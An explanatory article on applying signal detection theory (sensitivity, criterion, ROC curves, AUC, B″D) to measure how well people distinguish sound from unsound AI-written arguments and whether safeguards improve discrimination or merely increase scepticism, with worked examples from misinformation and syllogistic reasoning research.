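# Measuring whether people can tell sound AI-generated arguments from unsound ones: sensitivity and response bias

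## Why is it not enough to count how many bad AI arguments people reject?

People now read many arguments written by AI systems, such as the case for a medical treatment, a reading of a clause in a lease, or an answer to a moral question. Researchers want to know how well readers tell the good arguments from the bad ones, and whether aids such as warnings and questions help. Their main tool comes from signal detection theory, a framework for studying decisions based on uncertain evidence. The theory measures sensitivity and response bias separately. Sensitivity is how well a person tells good items from bad ones, and response bias is their general tendency to accept or reject items regardless of quality.

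An invented example shows why the split matters. Anna and Ben each read ten AI-written arguments, five sound and five unsound. Each accepts four of the sound arguments and three of the unsound ones. A researcher then warns them that the AI often makes mistakes and gives them ten more arguments of the same difficulty. Both now reject four of the five unsound arguments, up from two. Anyone who counts only the unsound arguments rejected will conclude that the warning worked equally well for both.

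Their answers on the sound arguments differ, though. Anna still accepts four out of five, and Ben accepts two.

| | Sound arguments accepted (of 5) | Unsound arguments accepted (of 5) | Correct judgments (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben, no warning | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Anna, with warning | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Ben, with warning | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Ben has rejected two more bad arguments and two more good ones, so he is right as often as before. Five arguments of each kind are too few to separate skill from luck, but if the same proportions held over hundreds, Anna would have become a better judge of arguments, while Ben would only trust the AI less. Someone who rejected all ten arguments without reading them would score higher than both of them on the researcher's count, because that person would have rejected all five bad ones.

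The cognitive scientist Tom Stafford makes the same point about false news in *Helping people spot misinformation*. He writes that people can flag more of it either because they discriminate better or because they have become more sceptical of everything. Memory researchers can make a similar error by counting only correct "yes" answers. If a person studies 25 faces and then says "yes, I saw that one" to each of the same 25, they could have an excellent memory or be an amnesiac who says yes to every face. The test must also include new faces to distinguish the two. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its article on signal detection theory, calls testing only one kind of item a mistake that is still surprisingly common.

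### Sound arguments and safeguards

Logicians use "valid" and "sound" more strictly than people do in everyday speech. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, a deductive argument is valid if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion was false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are actually true. A deductive argument is therefore unsound if it is invalid or has a false premise.

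Most philosophers would call the following argument sound. Nobody can know what is false. It is false that Hillary Clinton won the 2016 US presidential election. Therefore nobody knows that she won it. The material comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, which also notes that Allan Hazlett denies that "knows" applies only to truths, based on how people ordinarily talk. A reader who agreed with Hazlett would call the argument valid but still reject it, because they would think the first premise is false.

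The Provability Argument, which the philosopher James Rachels discusses in *Some Basic Points about Arguments*, is a valid argument with a doubtful premise. Its premises are that if there were objective truth in ethics, we could prove some moral opinions true and others false, and that we cannot do this for any moral opinion. Its conclusion is that there is no objective truth in ethics. The conclusion follows from the premises, but Rachels objects to the second premise because people prove modest moral claims all the time. For example, a student can show that a test was unfair by pointing out that nobody could finish it in the time allowed and that it covered material the class had never seen.

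The argument Rachels calls the Cultural Differences Argument is invalid. Its premises are that some societies have thought infanticide acceptable and others have thought it odious, and its conclusion is that infanticide is neither objectively right nor objectively wrong. The premises are about what people believe, but the conclusion is about what is true. Rachels points out that some societies have thought the world flat and others round, and it hardly follows that the world has no shape. A University of Maryland class outline, *James Rachels*, gives a similar argument and a second version with an added premise, that if moral codes differ between cultures then there is no objective truth in morality. The second version is valid, but the added premise is weak. A reader who has learned to look only for bad inferences would miss that weakness.

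Finding the flaw in any of these cases does not settle whether the conclusion is true, because an unsound argument can have a true conclusion. Rachels's deliberately silly example goes from "the earth has one moon" and "John F. Kennedy was assassinated" to "snow is white". Accepting an argument therefore means judging that it is sound, which takes more than agreeing with its conclusion. Because arguments certified as sound are rare and most everyday arguments are not deductive proofs, experimenters use stand-ins, such as an argument with no planted fallacy or one that reaches the correct answer to a problem.

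A safeguard is any feature, training or instruction meant to help people judge AI arguments for themselves. The simplest is a warning next to the AI's answer. A designer can also prompt readers to reflect before they decide, ask them guiding questions ("which premise would you doubt first?"), or have a second AI system criticise the first one's argument. Training in advance also counts. Inoculation, the best-known kind in misinformation research, teaches people to recognise signs such as polarising rhetoric and emotional manipulation, using an example that the trainer refutes on the spot. Researchers still dispute whether inoculation makes people better at telling good content from bad or more likely to reject both. A filter that deletes bad arguments before anyone sees them is not a safeguard, because readers never get to judge them.

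In the experiments in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), participants were less accurate at detecting fallacies after a language model had given the arguments an emotional framing, which is a reason to help people spot fallacies.

### Four outcomes and two curves

When a reader accepts or rejects an argument, there are four possible outcomes, two correct and two incorrect, and each has a name in signal detection theory.

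| | Reader accepts | Reader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | Hit | Miss |
| Unsound argument | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Here, the hit rate is the share of sound arguments that a person accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unsound arguments that they accept. Some misinformation research defines hits the other way round. Stafford, for instance, counts correctly flagging a false story as a hit. This switch leaves sensitivity unchanged but reverses the sign of the response bias, so a reader who misses it can mistake growing distrust for growing trust.

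The idea behind these terms goes back to Gustav Fechner, who studied the perception of weight in the nineteenth century. Fechner proposed that random noise in the nervous system makes the same object feel heavier on some lifts than on others. Someone who repeatedly compares a 20-gram weight with an 18-gram weight will therefore sometimes judge the lighter one to be heavier. On this account, the lighter weight did feel heavier on that occasion, so the person was not guessing.

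Convincingness can be treated in the same way as heaviness. Each argument strikes the reader as more or less convincing. Sound arguments seem more convincing on average, but a sound argument may be clumsy or start from an unfamiliar premise, and fluent prose may hide the gap in an unsound one. Two bell-shaped curves along a horizontal scale of convincingness can represent this, with unsound arguments on the left and sound ones on the right. Each curve shows how arguments of that kind are spread along the scale, with most near the middle of the curve and few at the edges. Where the curves overlap, some unsound arguments seem more convincing than some sound ones.

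The reader still has to say yes or no, so they need a cut-off, called the criterion. They accept arguments that seem more convincing than the criterion and reject the rest. The hit rate is the share of the right-hand curve that lies beyond the criterion, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the left-hand curve that lies beyond it. Sensitivity is the distance between the peaks of the two curves.

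Sliding the cut-off to the right lowers both rates, because the reader rejects more arguments of both kinds. The hit rate can hold steady while the false-alarm rate falls only if the humps move apart. Ben's answers before and after the warning fit the same pair of humps, about 0.6 of a standard deviation apart (the standard deviation is the usual measure of a curve's width), and his cut-off has moved to the right by a little over one standard deviation. Anna's humps were also 0.6 apart before the warning, but afterwards they are about 1.7 apart. The criterion is usually measured from the midpoint between the humps, and on that measure Anna has grown more cautious too, though only half as much as Ben. A safeguard can easily make readers more cautious and better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones at the same time.

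Ben may be demanding more of an argument before he accepts it, or the warning may have made every AI argument seem slightly worse to him while his demands stayed the same. Both explanations predict the same numbers. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues describe this ambiguity in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News* for headlines that people have seen before. Repetition might lower the reader's threshold, or it might make the headlines seem truer. We don't need to know which explanation is right to determine whether a warning helps Ben tell sound arguments from unsound ones.

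The picture also suggests what to expect from different safeguards before anyone runs a study. A warning shown beside every AI answer contains no information about which answers are bad. It can move the cut-off directly, but it can separate the humps only if it changes how people read, say by getting them to check each premise. A critic that picks out a doubtful premise in a specific argument does supply that information, although one that finds fault with everything would push its users towards Ben's pattern. Batailler and colleagues make a related point about news sources. Relying on an outlet's reputation may well make readers right more often in a given environment, but it is not evidence that they can tell true from false by the content.

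Psychologists have already applied this model to reasoning as well as sensations. In *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, the horizontal scale is "argument strength", and people endorse a syllogism (a two-premise argument like the one concluding that Socrates is mortal) as valid when its strength exceeds their criterion. It is harder to say whether the same curves describe how people judge longer, messier arguments.

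### From radar to fake news

The mathematics grew out of radar. Operators had to pick weak signals out of noise, and an operator who reported every flicker would never miss an aircraft but would raise many false alarms. In 1947 Jess Marcum, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, wrote a memorandum on detecting targets by pulsed radar that, according to the John Templeton Foundation, laid the groundwork for the field. The theory was developed in the 1950s in the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote the mathematical papers on ideal detectors, and Wilson "Spike" Tanner applied the ideas to human perception. David Green and John Swets extended Tanner's work into a general account of how people detect and discriminate sensory stimuli. Their 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, became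 the standard reference.

From there the method spread to memory, medical diagnosis and eyewitness testimony. One result from memory research resembles the worry about safeguards. Hypnosis has a reputation for helping people remember, and people under hypnosis do report more true memories, but they also report more false ones. According to Psych Web's *theory of signal detection*, their sensitivity did not change, and they had only become more willing to say yes. Like Ben's warning, hypnosis seems to help but only shifts the cut-off, in this case in the opposite direction.

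Batailler and colleagues used the method to study how people tell real news from fake. They argued that many earlier studies had failed to separate the ability to tell the two apart from the habit of calling things fake. They reanalysed existing data on headlines and found that people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were better at telling real from fake. In the pooled data, these people were also somewhat more inclined to call any headline fake. More recently, Schemer, Tulin and Hameleers (2026) applied the method to true and false claims about Russia's war against Ukraine in *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?*.

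*Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) and *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) use the same two measures to study how well people can tell AI-made content from human-made content, which is a different question. A person could do this very well and still be poor at spotting bad inferences, since knowing who wrote an argument does not settle whether it is sound.

### What a wrong rejection costs

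Rejecting a sound argument (a miss) can harm someone who turns to an AI for reasoning, just as accepting a bad one (a false alarm) can. Suppose a woman plans to put her savings into shares of the company she works for, and the AI gives her the sound argument that if the company fails, she will lose her job and her savings together. If she rejects the argument, she carries on with the plan. Nothing at that point shows her that she has made a mistake, whereas if she had accepted a bad argument, she might have discovered the error when she acted on it.

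A sound argument always has a true conclusion, so a person who denies that conclusion is wrong about it. They are also wrong about a premise or a step in the reasoning, because, as Pryor explains in *Vocabulary Describing Arguments*, anyone who disagrees with a conclusion must hold either that a premise is false or that the reasoning fails. Accepting an unsound argument is also a mistake, since the argument gives its conclusion no support, but the conclusion may still be true.

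In research on news, Bertram Gawronski, Lea Nahon and Nyx Ng conclude that partisan bias more often makes people doubt true information (a miss) than believe false information (a false alarm). They add, according to the John Templeton Foundation's summary of their paper, that the two errors probably need different remedies. Their finding is about political claims, and the balance could well be different for AI arguments, because it depends on how many of the arguments are unsound and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Someone whose AI is usually wrong has good reason to set a strict cut-off for accepting its arguments.

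General distrust also tends to affect some information more than others. Batailler and colleagues prefer measures that help people tell true news from false to measures that only raise distrust of the news media, and they worry most about distrust that falls mainly on information people do not want to hear. A warning about AI could have the same effect. If the two sound arguments Ben rejected after the warning were the two that went against his own opinions, the warning made it easier for him to keep those opinions, yet it would still look like a success if we counted only the bad arguments he rejected.

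## How are sensitivity and response bias calculated, and which common scores confuse them?

A researcher can calculate both measures from the hit rate, H, and the false-alarm rate, F. The formulas for sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a share and gives the point on a bell curve below which that share of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. Similarly, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.30) is −0.52, where the minus sign means the point is below the middle. Spreadsheets and statistics programs include the function (NORM.S.INV in Excel, qnorm in R).

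Both formulas follow from the two overlapping curves. If zero is halfway between the peaks, the curve for unsound arguments peaks at −d′/2 and the curve for sound ones at +d′/2. The reader accepts whatever lies above the cut-off c. The peak of the sound curve is d′/2 − c above the cut-off, so z(H) equals d′/2 − c. Likewise, z(F) equals −d′/2 − c. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives d′. Adding them gives −2c, so c is −½ times their sum. The minus sign makes a positive c mean reluctance to accept. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, point out that some authors omit the minus sign, so the same number can mean a strict reader in one study and a lenient reader in another.

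### Two safeguards with the same count of rejected arguments

Suppose a reader judges 500 sound and 500 unsound AI arguments without a safeguard, and accepts 400 of the sound ones and 250 of the unsound ones. The reader then judges two more sets of the same size and difficulty, one with Safeguard A and one with Safeguard B.

| | Sound accepted (H) | Unsound accepted (F) | d′ | c | Correct judgments | H − F |
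|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 | 65% | 30 points |
| Safeguard A | 62.4% | 30% | 0.84 | +0.10 | 66% | 32 points |
| Safeguard B | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 | 75% | 50 points |

Without a safeguard, d′ is 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 and c is −½ (0.84 + 0) = −0.42, so the reader is lenient. With Safeguard A, z(H) is 0.32 and z(F) is −0.52, so d′ is again 0.32 + 0.52 = 0.84, and c is −½ (0.32 − 0.52) = +0.10. With Safeguard B, d′ is 0.84 + 0.52, or 1.37 using unrounded values, and c is −0.16.

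Both safeguards cut the number of unsound arguments the reader accepts from 250 to 150. Safeguard A also makes the reader accept 88 fewer sound arguments, and it doesn't change how well the reader tells the two kinds apart. Safeguard B improves discrimination and makes the reader slightly less lenient.

Psychologists have found real counterparts to Safeguard A. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, instructions to jurors about the meaning of "reasonable doubt" change how willing they are to convict, but not how well they distinguish guilty defendants from innocent ones. They also describe quality-control inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in response bias, and the remedies for that would not help if the inspectors were losing sensitivity.

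### Plain accuracy and H − F

The share of correct judgments counts both kinds of error and puts safeguard B well ahead, but it also shows a small gain for A, from 65% to 66%, although the reader's discrimination has not changed. The difference H − F, which memory researchers often report as a "corrected" hit rate, also rises under A, from 30 to 32 points. When a set contains equal numbers of sound and unsound arguments, the two scores give the same information, because the share correct is one half plus half of H − F.

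The gain comes from moving the cut-off. For any fixed d′, accuracy on a balanced set is highest when c is 0, and Safeguard A moved c from −0.42 to +0.10, which is closer to 0. The gain was only one percentage point because the reader in this example was only mildly lenient to begin with. Someone with the same d′ of 0.84 and a c of −1.5 accepts 97% of sound arguments and 86% of unsound ones, and is right 56% of the time. If a warning moves that person's c to 0 and leaves d′ at 0.84, they will accept 66% of sound arguments and 34% of unsound ones, and be right 66% of the time. That ten-point gain is a large effect for a warning.

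If a harsher warning then pushed c on to +1.5, accuracy would fall back to 56%. The same kind of change can therefore raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on where the reader's cut-off started. A gain from a better-placed cut-off can still be useful, but it will not carry over to a setting where the reader should be more or less strict.

Stanislaw and Todorov list H, F, H − F and the share correct as scores that mix sensitivity with bias. H or F alone is the worst, as Anna's and Ben's answers showed, but some published studies still report only one. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2024) describes an experiment in which people watched a short video about a manipulative technique, such as the false dichotomy, and then had to name the technique in a statement that used it. Viewers did better than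 people who had not seen the video, but every statement used a technique, so the experiment doesn't show whether viewers would also have found false dichotomies in statements that had none.

### A bias measure that fails when people are guessing

Many studies report bias as β instead of c. β is the height of the sound curve at the cut-off divided by the height of the unsound curve there. A value of 1 is neutral, and higher values mean the person is reluctant to accept arguments. Stanislaw and Todorov note that changes in d′ affect β but not c. The natural logarithm of β equals c multiplied by d′, so if d′ is close to 0, β is close to 1 however strict or lenient the person is.

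This happened in an experiment on a different judgment, whether a teammate in an online chat was an AI. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 786 people worked in small groups that could include undisclosed AI agents. Afterwards, they called 31.7% of their AI teammates AI, and 27.6% of their human ones. That gives a d′ of 0.117, barely above chance. Yan and colleagues report a β of 1.065 and describe it as a slight tendency to answer "human".

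The same two rates give a c of about +0.54, a strong tendency not to say "AI". Part of this comes from counting "not sure" answers as failures to say "AI", but c is still about +0.37 without them. The experiment's main finding, the low d′, does not depend on this. But if a safeguard had made these people much more suspicious without making them any better at the task, β would have shown little of the change.

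### Rates of 0 and 1

The formulas fail when a reader accepts all of the sound arguments or none of the unsound ones, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. This happens often in short experiments. For example, a reader who accepts eight of ten sound arguments and none of ten unsound ones has an F of 0 and an infinite d′, but would probably accept an unsound argument in a longer test.

The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of arguments of each kind. The reader's hit rate becomes 8.5/11, or 0.77, and the false-alarm rate becomes 0.5/11, or 0.05, which gives a d′ of 2.44 and a c of +0.47. Proponents of this correction apply it to every reader, including those whose rates are not extreme. Another common method changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of arguments of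 that kind.

Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, compared the two methods by simulating thousands of experiments with a known true d′. Adding 0.5 and 1 usually gave less biased estimates, and its bias was always towards too low a d′, while the 1/(2N) method could err in either direction. Both methods became more biased as the simulated people became more lenient. For example, when the true d′ was 1 and the false-alarm rate was 95%, the 1/(2N) method gave an average d′ of 0.56 with 100 trials and 0.95 with 400.

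This matters for studies of safeguards because many readers may start out accepting nearly everything an AI tells them, and a short test will underestimate their d′. A warning that makes them stricter will reduce that error, so their estimated d′ can rise even if the warning taught them nothing. The best protection is to use more arguments and avoid very easy ones. Regression models that analyse many readers together also help, and Hautus recommends asking people for ratings because ratings make extreme rates less common.

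### When one pair of rates is not enough

Even when people judge many arguments, one hit rate and one false-alarm rate can mislead. *Measuring memory is harder than you think* (Brady, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Tim and John, who each see 1,000 objects and later have to tell them apart from 1,000 new ones. Tim says "old" to 900 of the old objects and 500 of the new ones, while John says "old" to 800 of the old objects and 150 of the new ones. John has higher accuracy (82.5% against 70%), H − F (65 points against 40) and d′ (1.88 against 1.28).

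But Brady and colleagues designed the example so that Tim has the better memory. If Tim used John's stricter cut-off, he would say "old" to 850 of the old objects and only 100 of the new ones, doing better than John on both. Nobody could learn this from the first set of answers, because Tim used only one cut-off for them.

The formula for d′ assumes that both curves are normal (the standard bell shape) and equally wide. Tim's numbers don't fit this assumption. For normal curves to match both of his pairs of rates, the curve for old objects would have to be about five times as wide as the curve for new ones. This is an extreme case, but smaller differences in width cause problems too.

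Suppose sound arguments vary more than unsound ones in how convincing they seem, so their curve is 1.25 times as wide. A reader who accepts 80% of sound arguments and 50% of unsound ones then becomes stricter and accepts only 30% of the unsound ones. If the curves were equally wide, H would drop to 62.4%, as it did with Safeguard A. With the wider curve, it drops only to 66%, and the formula gives a d′ of 0.95 instead of 0.84, so the reader seems to have improved despite only becoming stricter. A yes/no experiment cannot reveal this problem, because a single pair of rates gives no information about the widths of the curves.

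### Ratings, the ROC curve and AUC

Rating scales avoid this by providing several cut-offs at once. The reader rates each argument from 1 (not at all convincing) to 7 (completely convincing), or gives a yes/no answer and then says how confident they are. With three levels of confidence, the combined answers form a six-point scale from "certainly unsound" to "certainly sound".

The researcher first calculates H and F under the strictest rule, which counts an argument as accepted only if the reader gave it a 7. The next rule counts 6s and 7s, the next 5s, 6s and 7s, and so on, so a seven-point scale gives six pairs of rates. The table shows these pairs for a reader modelled by Higham and colleagues, who used true and fake news, but the calculation is the same for arguments. The reader's two curves are one standard deviation apart, and so are neighbouring cut-offs.

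| Ratings that count as acceptance | F | H |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| 6 or 7 | 0.023 | 0.159 |
| 5 to 7 | 0.159 | 0.500 |
| 4 to 7 | 0.500 | 0.841 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.841 | 0.977 |
| 2 to 7 | 0.977 | 0.999 |

The ROC curve plots these pairs, with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical axis. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the reader accepts nothing, to the top right, where the reader accepts everything. A reader who cannot tell sound arguments from unsound ones produces a straight diagonal line. The better the reader is at telling them apart, the further the curve bends towards the top left corner. A change in strictness only moves the points along the curve, towards the bottom left as the reader becomes stricter and towards the top right as the reader becomes more lenient.

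The area under this curve, the AUC, measures sensitivity. It is 0.5 for the diagonal line and 1 for a perfect reader. The simplest way to calculate it is to join the points with straight lines and add up the areas of the strips underneath, which gives 0.74 for the reader in the table. The true area under the smooth curve is 0.76. This method generally gives a slightly low result because the straight lines cut across the bend in the curve.

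AUC is also the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen sound argument higher than a randomly chosen unsound one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a reader rates three sound arguments 6, 5 and 3, and two unsound ones 4 and 2. The sound argument has the higher rating in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Only the order of the ratings matters, so someone who never goes above 4 can have the same AUC as someone who uses the whole scale.

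If the curves are normal and equally wide, AUC and d′ are two ways of writing the same thing:

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a share. The √2 comes from comparing impressions of two arguments, each with its own random variation, so the difference between them varies √2 times as much as one impression does. In the two-safeguard example, AUC is 0.72 without a safeguard, 0.72 with A and 0.83 with B.

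Ratings also allow a researcher to check the widths. If the curves are normal, plotting z(H) against z(F) for all the cut-offs gives a straight line, and its slope, s, is the width of the unsound curve divided by the width of the sound one. A slope of 1 means that d′ is safe to use. Otherwise, the researcher can use a version that allows for unequal widths:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

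When s is 1, d_a equals d′. For the reader whose sound curve was 1.25 times as wide, s is 0.8, and d_a is 0.93 both before and after the reader becomes stricter. The corresponding area under the ROC curve is Φ(d_a/√2), which Stanislaw and Todorov consider the best measure of sensitivity wherever the data allow it. *Stop using d′ and start using da*, by Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein, examines how often each measure shows a difference in memory that does not exist, and recommends d_a. We would need data on arguments to know whether ratings of arguments produce curves of unequal width.

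### B″D, the bias measure that goes with AUC

AUC says nothing about strictness, so researchers who use it need a second number for bias. Misinformation researchers often choose B″D, which the psychologist Wayne Donaldson proposed in 1992. Pallier (2002), in *Computing discriminability and bias with the R software*, gives the formula:

B″D = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − H × F] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + H × F]

The first product is the chance that a reader rejects both a random sound argument and a random unsound one, and the second is the chance that the reader accepts both. B″D compares the two. It runs from −1, for someone who accepts everything, to +1, for someone who rejects everything, and 0 means no bias. In the example, it is −0.60 without a safeguard, +0.17 with Safeguard A and −0.26 with Safeguard B. The three conditions fall in the same order on c.

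On a rating scale, each cut-off has its own B″D. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, calculate B″D at every point of a seven-point scale and average the results for each person. They also calculate each person's AUC.

B″D is c calculated with logistic curves (bell-shaped, with slightly fatter tails) instead of normal ones, then squeezed into the range from −1 to +1. It therefore assumes a shape for the curves, although it has a reputation for not doing so. Because of the squeezing, equal steps in B″D are not equal steps in strictness. For example, a change from 0.8 to 0.9 takes a bigger move of the cut-off than a change from 0 to 0.1.

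### Asking which of two arguments is better

Another method avoids the cut-off by showing the reader two arguments, one sound and one unsound, and asking which is better. Because one is always sound, the reader's general suspicion of AI arguments doesn't affect the choice. The share of correct picks therefore measures sensitivity alone, and if the curves are normal it equals AUC. The reader in the example would pick the sound argument 72% of the time without a safeguard or with Safeguard A, and 83% of the time with Safeguard B.

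Brady and colleagues recommend this forced-choice format as the default for memory researchers who only want to know which condition or person does better. When a study must ask about one item at a time, they recommend ratings and an ROC curve. The forced-choice format has its own bias toward whichever argument comes first or is on the left, but experimenters can address this by randomizing the order.

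The main weakness of a forced-choice test for evaluating safeguards is that it cannot measure strictness. If a warning made people reject every AI argument, the test would show no change. The test also differs from ordinary chatbot use, where people usually get one argument at a time and have to decide whether to accept it. A forced-choice test can show whether a safeguard improves discrimination, but researchers also need ratings or yes/no answers to find out whether it changes strictness.

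### Difference scores

Studies that collect ratings often report a difference score instead of an ROC curve. The score is the mean rating of the sound or true items minus the mean rating of the unsound or false ones, and misinformation researchers call it "discernment". When a person becomes more suspicious of everything, the score stays the same only if both means fall by the same amount.

Higham and colleagues show that it does not. Ratings can change when judgments do not, as the lead author, Philip Higham, found when marking undergraduate essays. In Canada, he was used to giving an average of about 70%. When he moved to Britain, where 70% is a first-class mark, he had to re-mark his first batch to bring the average down to about 62%. He thought no worse of any essay than before, but an essay now had to be better to get the same mark.

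The paper then models three ways of using a seven-point scale. In all three, the curves for true and fake items are one standard deviation apart, so the ability to distinguish true items from fake ones is identical.

| Use of the scale | Mean rating, true items | Mean rating, fake items | Difference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scale, no bias | 4.50 | 3.50 | 0.997 |
| Strict, mostly low ratings | 2.75 | 1.56 | 1.184 |
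| Mostly 1s and 7s, no bias | 5.09 | 2.91 | 2.180 |

The difference score more than doubles between the first and third rows, though the only difference between them is how readily people give extreme ratings. AUC varies by only 0.019 across all three rows, probably because the straight lines between the points miss slightly different amounts of the area when the points move.

A mean rating on this scale equals 1, plus the share of items rated 2 or higher, plus the share rated 3 or higher, and so on up to the share rated 7. The difference between two mean ratings is therefore the sum of H − F over the six cut-offs. In the ROC table above, the six gaps between H and F add up to 0.997 before rounding, which is the difference score in the first row. A difference score has the same weakness as H − F, because each gap is largest when its cut-off lies near the midpoint between the curves. In the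 third case, all six cut-offs are close to that midpoint, where the gap is 0.38, and six gaps of that size would add up to 2.30.

Strictness alone does not always raise the difference score. If the reader in the first row moved every cut-off two standard deviations towards strictness, keeping the same spacing, the score would fall from 0.997 to 0.84. The strict reader in the second row must also have cut-offs that are closer together, because the sum can never exceed 1 here when cut-offs are a full standard deviation apart. A warning about AI could therefore raise or lower the difference score without changing discrimination, depending on how it changes people's use of the scale, which researchers rarely know in advance.

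Higham and colleagues also found the problem in published data. In the first experiment of a 2022 paper, Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden tested *Bad News*, an online game meant to inoculate people against misinformation. Before and after playing, 1,216 people rated the reliability of nine social media posts, two true and seven fake, on a seven-point scale. Ratings of both kinds fell, but ratings of the fake posts fell further, so by the difference score the game had improved discernment.

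In the reanalysis of the same ratings, the average AUC was 0.82 before the game and 0.83 after it, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = .448). The Bayes factor was 0.04, so the data were about 25 times more likely if the game had no effect on AUC than if it had one. Average B″D rose clearly, from 0.11 to 0.25. The players had become more reluctant to call any post reliable, but no better at telling true posts from fake ones.

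Of the seven papers on inoculation games that the authors examined, only two measured discernment with difference scores. In both, there was a case where the difference score improved but ROC analysis showed only that players had become stricter. The reanalysis of *Bad News* gives a precise estimate for the average player, but it rests on only nine posts, two true and seven fake. Each player's AUC therefore comes from 14 pairs of a true and a fake post, and all the evidence about how the game affects trust in true news comes from the two true posts. Other true posts might have given a different AUC, and the original difference score also depended on the two that were used.

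## Does signal detection theory fit the way people judge arguments?

The formulas for d′ and c assume that arguments of each kind form a bell curve along a scale of convincingness. Psychologists who study reasoning tested this assumption before AI systems could write arguments, and disagreed about the results for about a decade. Most of their evidence comes from syllogisms. Participants read two premises and a conclusion, assume that the premises are true, and say whether the conclusion must follow. These studies therefore test judgments of validity, not soundness, so a hit is accepting a valid argument and a false alarm is accepting an invalid one.

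### Belief bias

*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* gives the example "All flowers have petals; all roses have petals; therefore, all roses are flowers." Many people call this argument valid, but it isn't. The same form would take us from "all cats are mammals" and "all dogs are mammals" to "all dogs are cats". The roses version seems better only because roses really are flowers. People accept more arguments when they already believe the conclusion, whether or not it follows. Psychologists call this belief bias.

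Evans, Barston and Pollard ran the classic experiment in 1983. Some of their syllogisms ended in a believable conclusion, such as "some addictive things are not cigarettes", and others in an unbelievable one, such as "some cigarettes are not addictive". When the conclusion was believable, participants accepted 92% of the valid arguments and 92% of the invalid ones. When it was unbelievable, they accepted 46% of the valid arguments and 8% of the invalid ones.

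Belief therefore made people accept more arguments of both kinds. It also seemed to make them reason worse, because H − F was 38 points for unbelievable conclusions and zero for believable ones. For three decades, most theorists of reasoning tried to explain this second effect. One theory was that people accept conclusions they believe without examining them, and examine the ones they doubt. Another was that people imagine a situation that fits the premises and, only if the conclusion seems false, look for a second situation that would refute it. Both theories imply that belief changes sensitivity.

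Belief bias is an error here only because participants have agreed to take the premises as given. Someone judging whether an argument is sound can reasonably use what they know about the conclusion, because a sound argument never has a false conclusion. So a reader who is stricter when an AI argues for something absurd may be using their knowledge well.

### Why the shape of the ROC curve matters

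H − F is a fair measure of reasoning only if the ROC is a straight line parallel to the diagonal. On such a line, H and F rise by the same amount when a reader becomes more lenient. On the curve that signal detection theory predicts, H − F shrinks when an already lenient reader becomes more lenient.

In 2010 Chad Dubé, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit tested which shape was right. They asked people to judge each syllogism valid or invalid and then rate their confidence from 1 to 3. In one of their experiments, 38 people each judged 32 syllogisms. *The neural correlates of belief bias* (Rotello and Heit, 2014) gives the acceptance rates, from which d′ and c can be calculated.

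| Conclusion | Valid accepted (H) | Invalid accepted (F) | H − F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 86% | 61% | 25 points | 0.80 | −0.68 |
| Unbelievable | 68% | 32% | 36 points | 0.94 | 0.00 |

By H − F, people reasoned 11 points worse when the conclusion was believable. F was 29 points higher for believable conclusions. If accuracy were unchanged, a straight line would put H 29 points higher too, at 97%, while a curve with a d′ of 0.94 would put it at 89%. H was actually 86%, much closer to the curve. When Dubé, Rotello and Heit plotted all the confidence levels, the points for believable and unbelievable arguments fell along roughly the same curve, with the believable ones further towards the lenient end. They concluded that belief changes the criterion but not reasoning accuracy.

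The straight line fits the 1983 results even worse. If we start from the rates for unbelievable conclusions and raise F to 92%, the line puts H at 130%, which is impossible. Under signal detection theory, the 1983 results still show a difference in sensitivity, with a d′ of 1.30 for the unbelievable conclusions and 0 for the believable ones. But d′ is hard to estimate when acceptance rates are this high. A reader with a d′ of 1.30 who accepted 92% of invalid arguments would accept over 99% of valid ones, so carelessly rejecting a few valid arguments could make them seem unable to tell the two apart.

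Rotello and Heit found a related mistake in brain-imaging studies. These studies compare arguments on which logic and belief agree (valid and believable, or invalid and unbelievable) with arguments on which they conflict. People are more often right when the two agree, and neuroscientists have taken this as evidence of a contest between an intuitive system and a logical one. But with equal numbers of each kind of argument, the difference in accuracy is

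½ [(H + F for believable conclusions) − (H + F for unbelievable conclusions)]

If people accept believable arguments more often than unbelievable ones, their accuracy is higher when logic and belief agree than when they conflict, however well they reason. In the table above, accuracy is 77% when the two agree and about 54% when they conflict.

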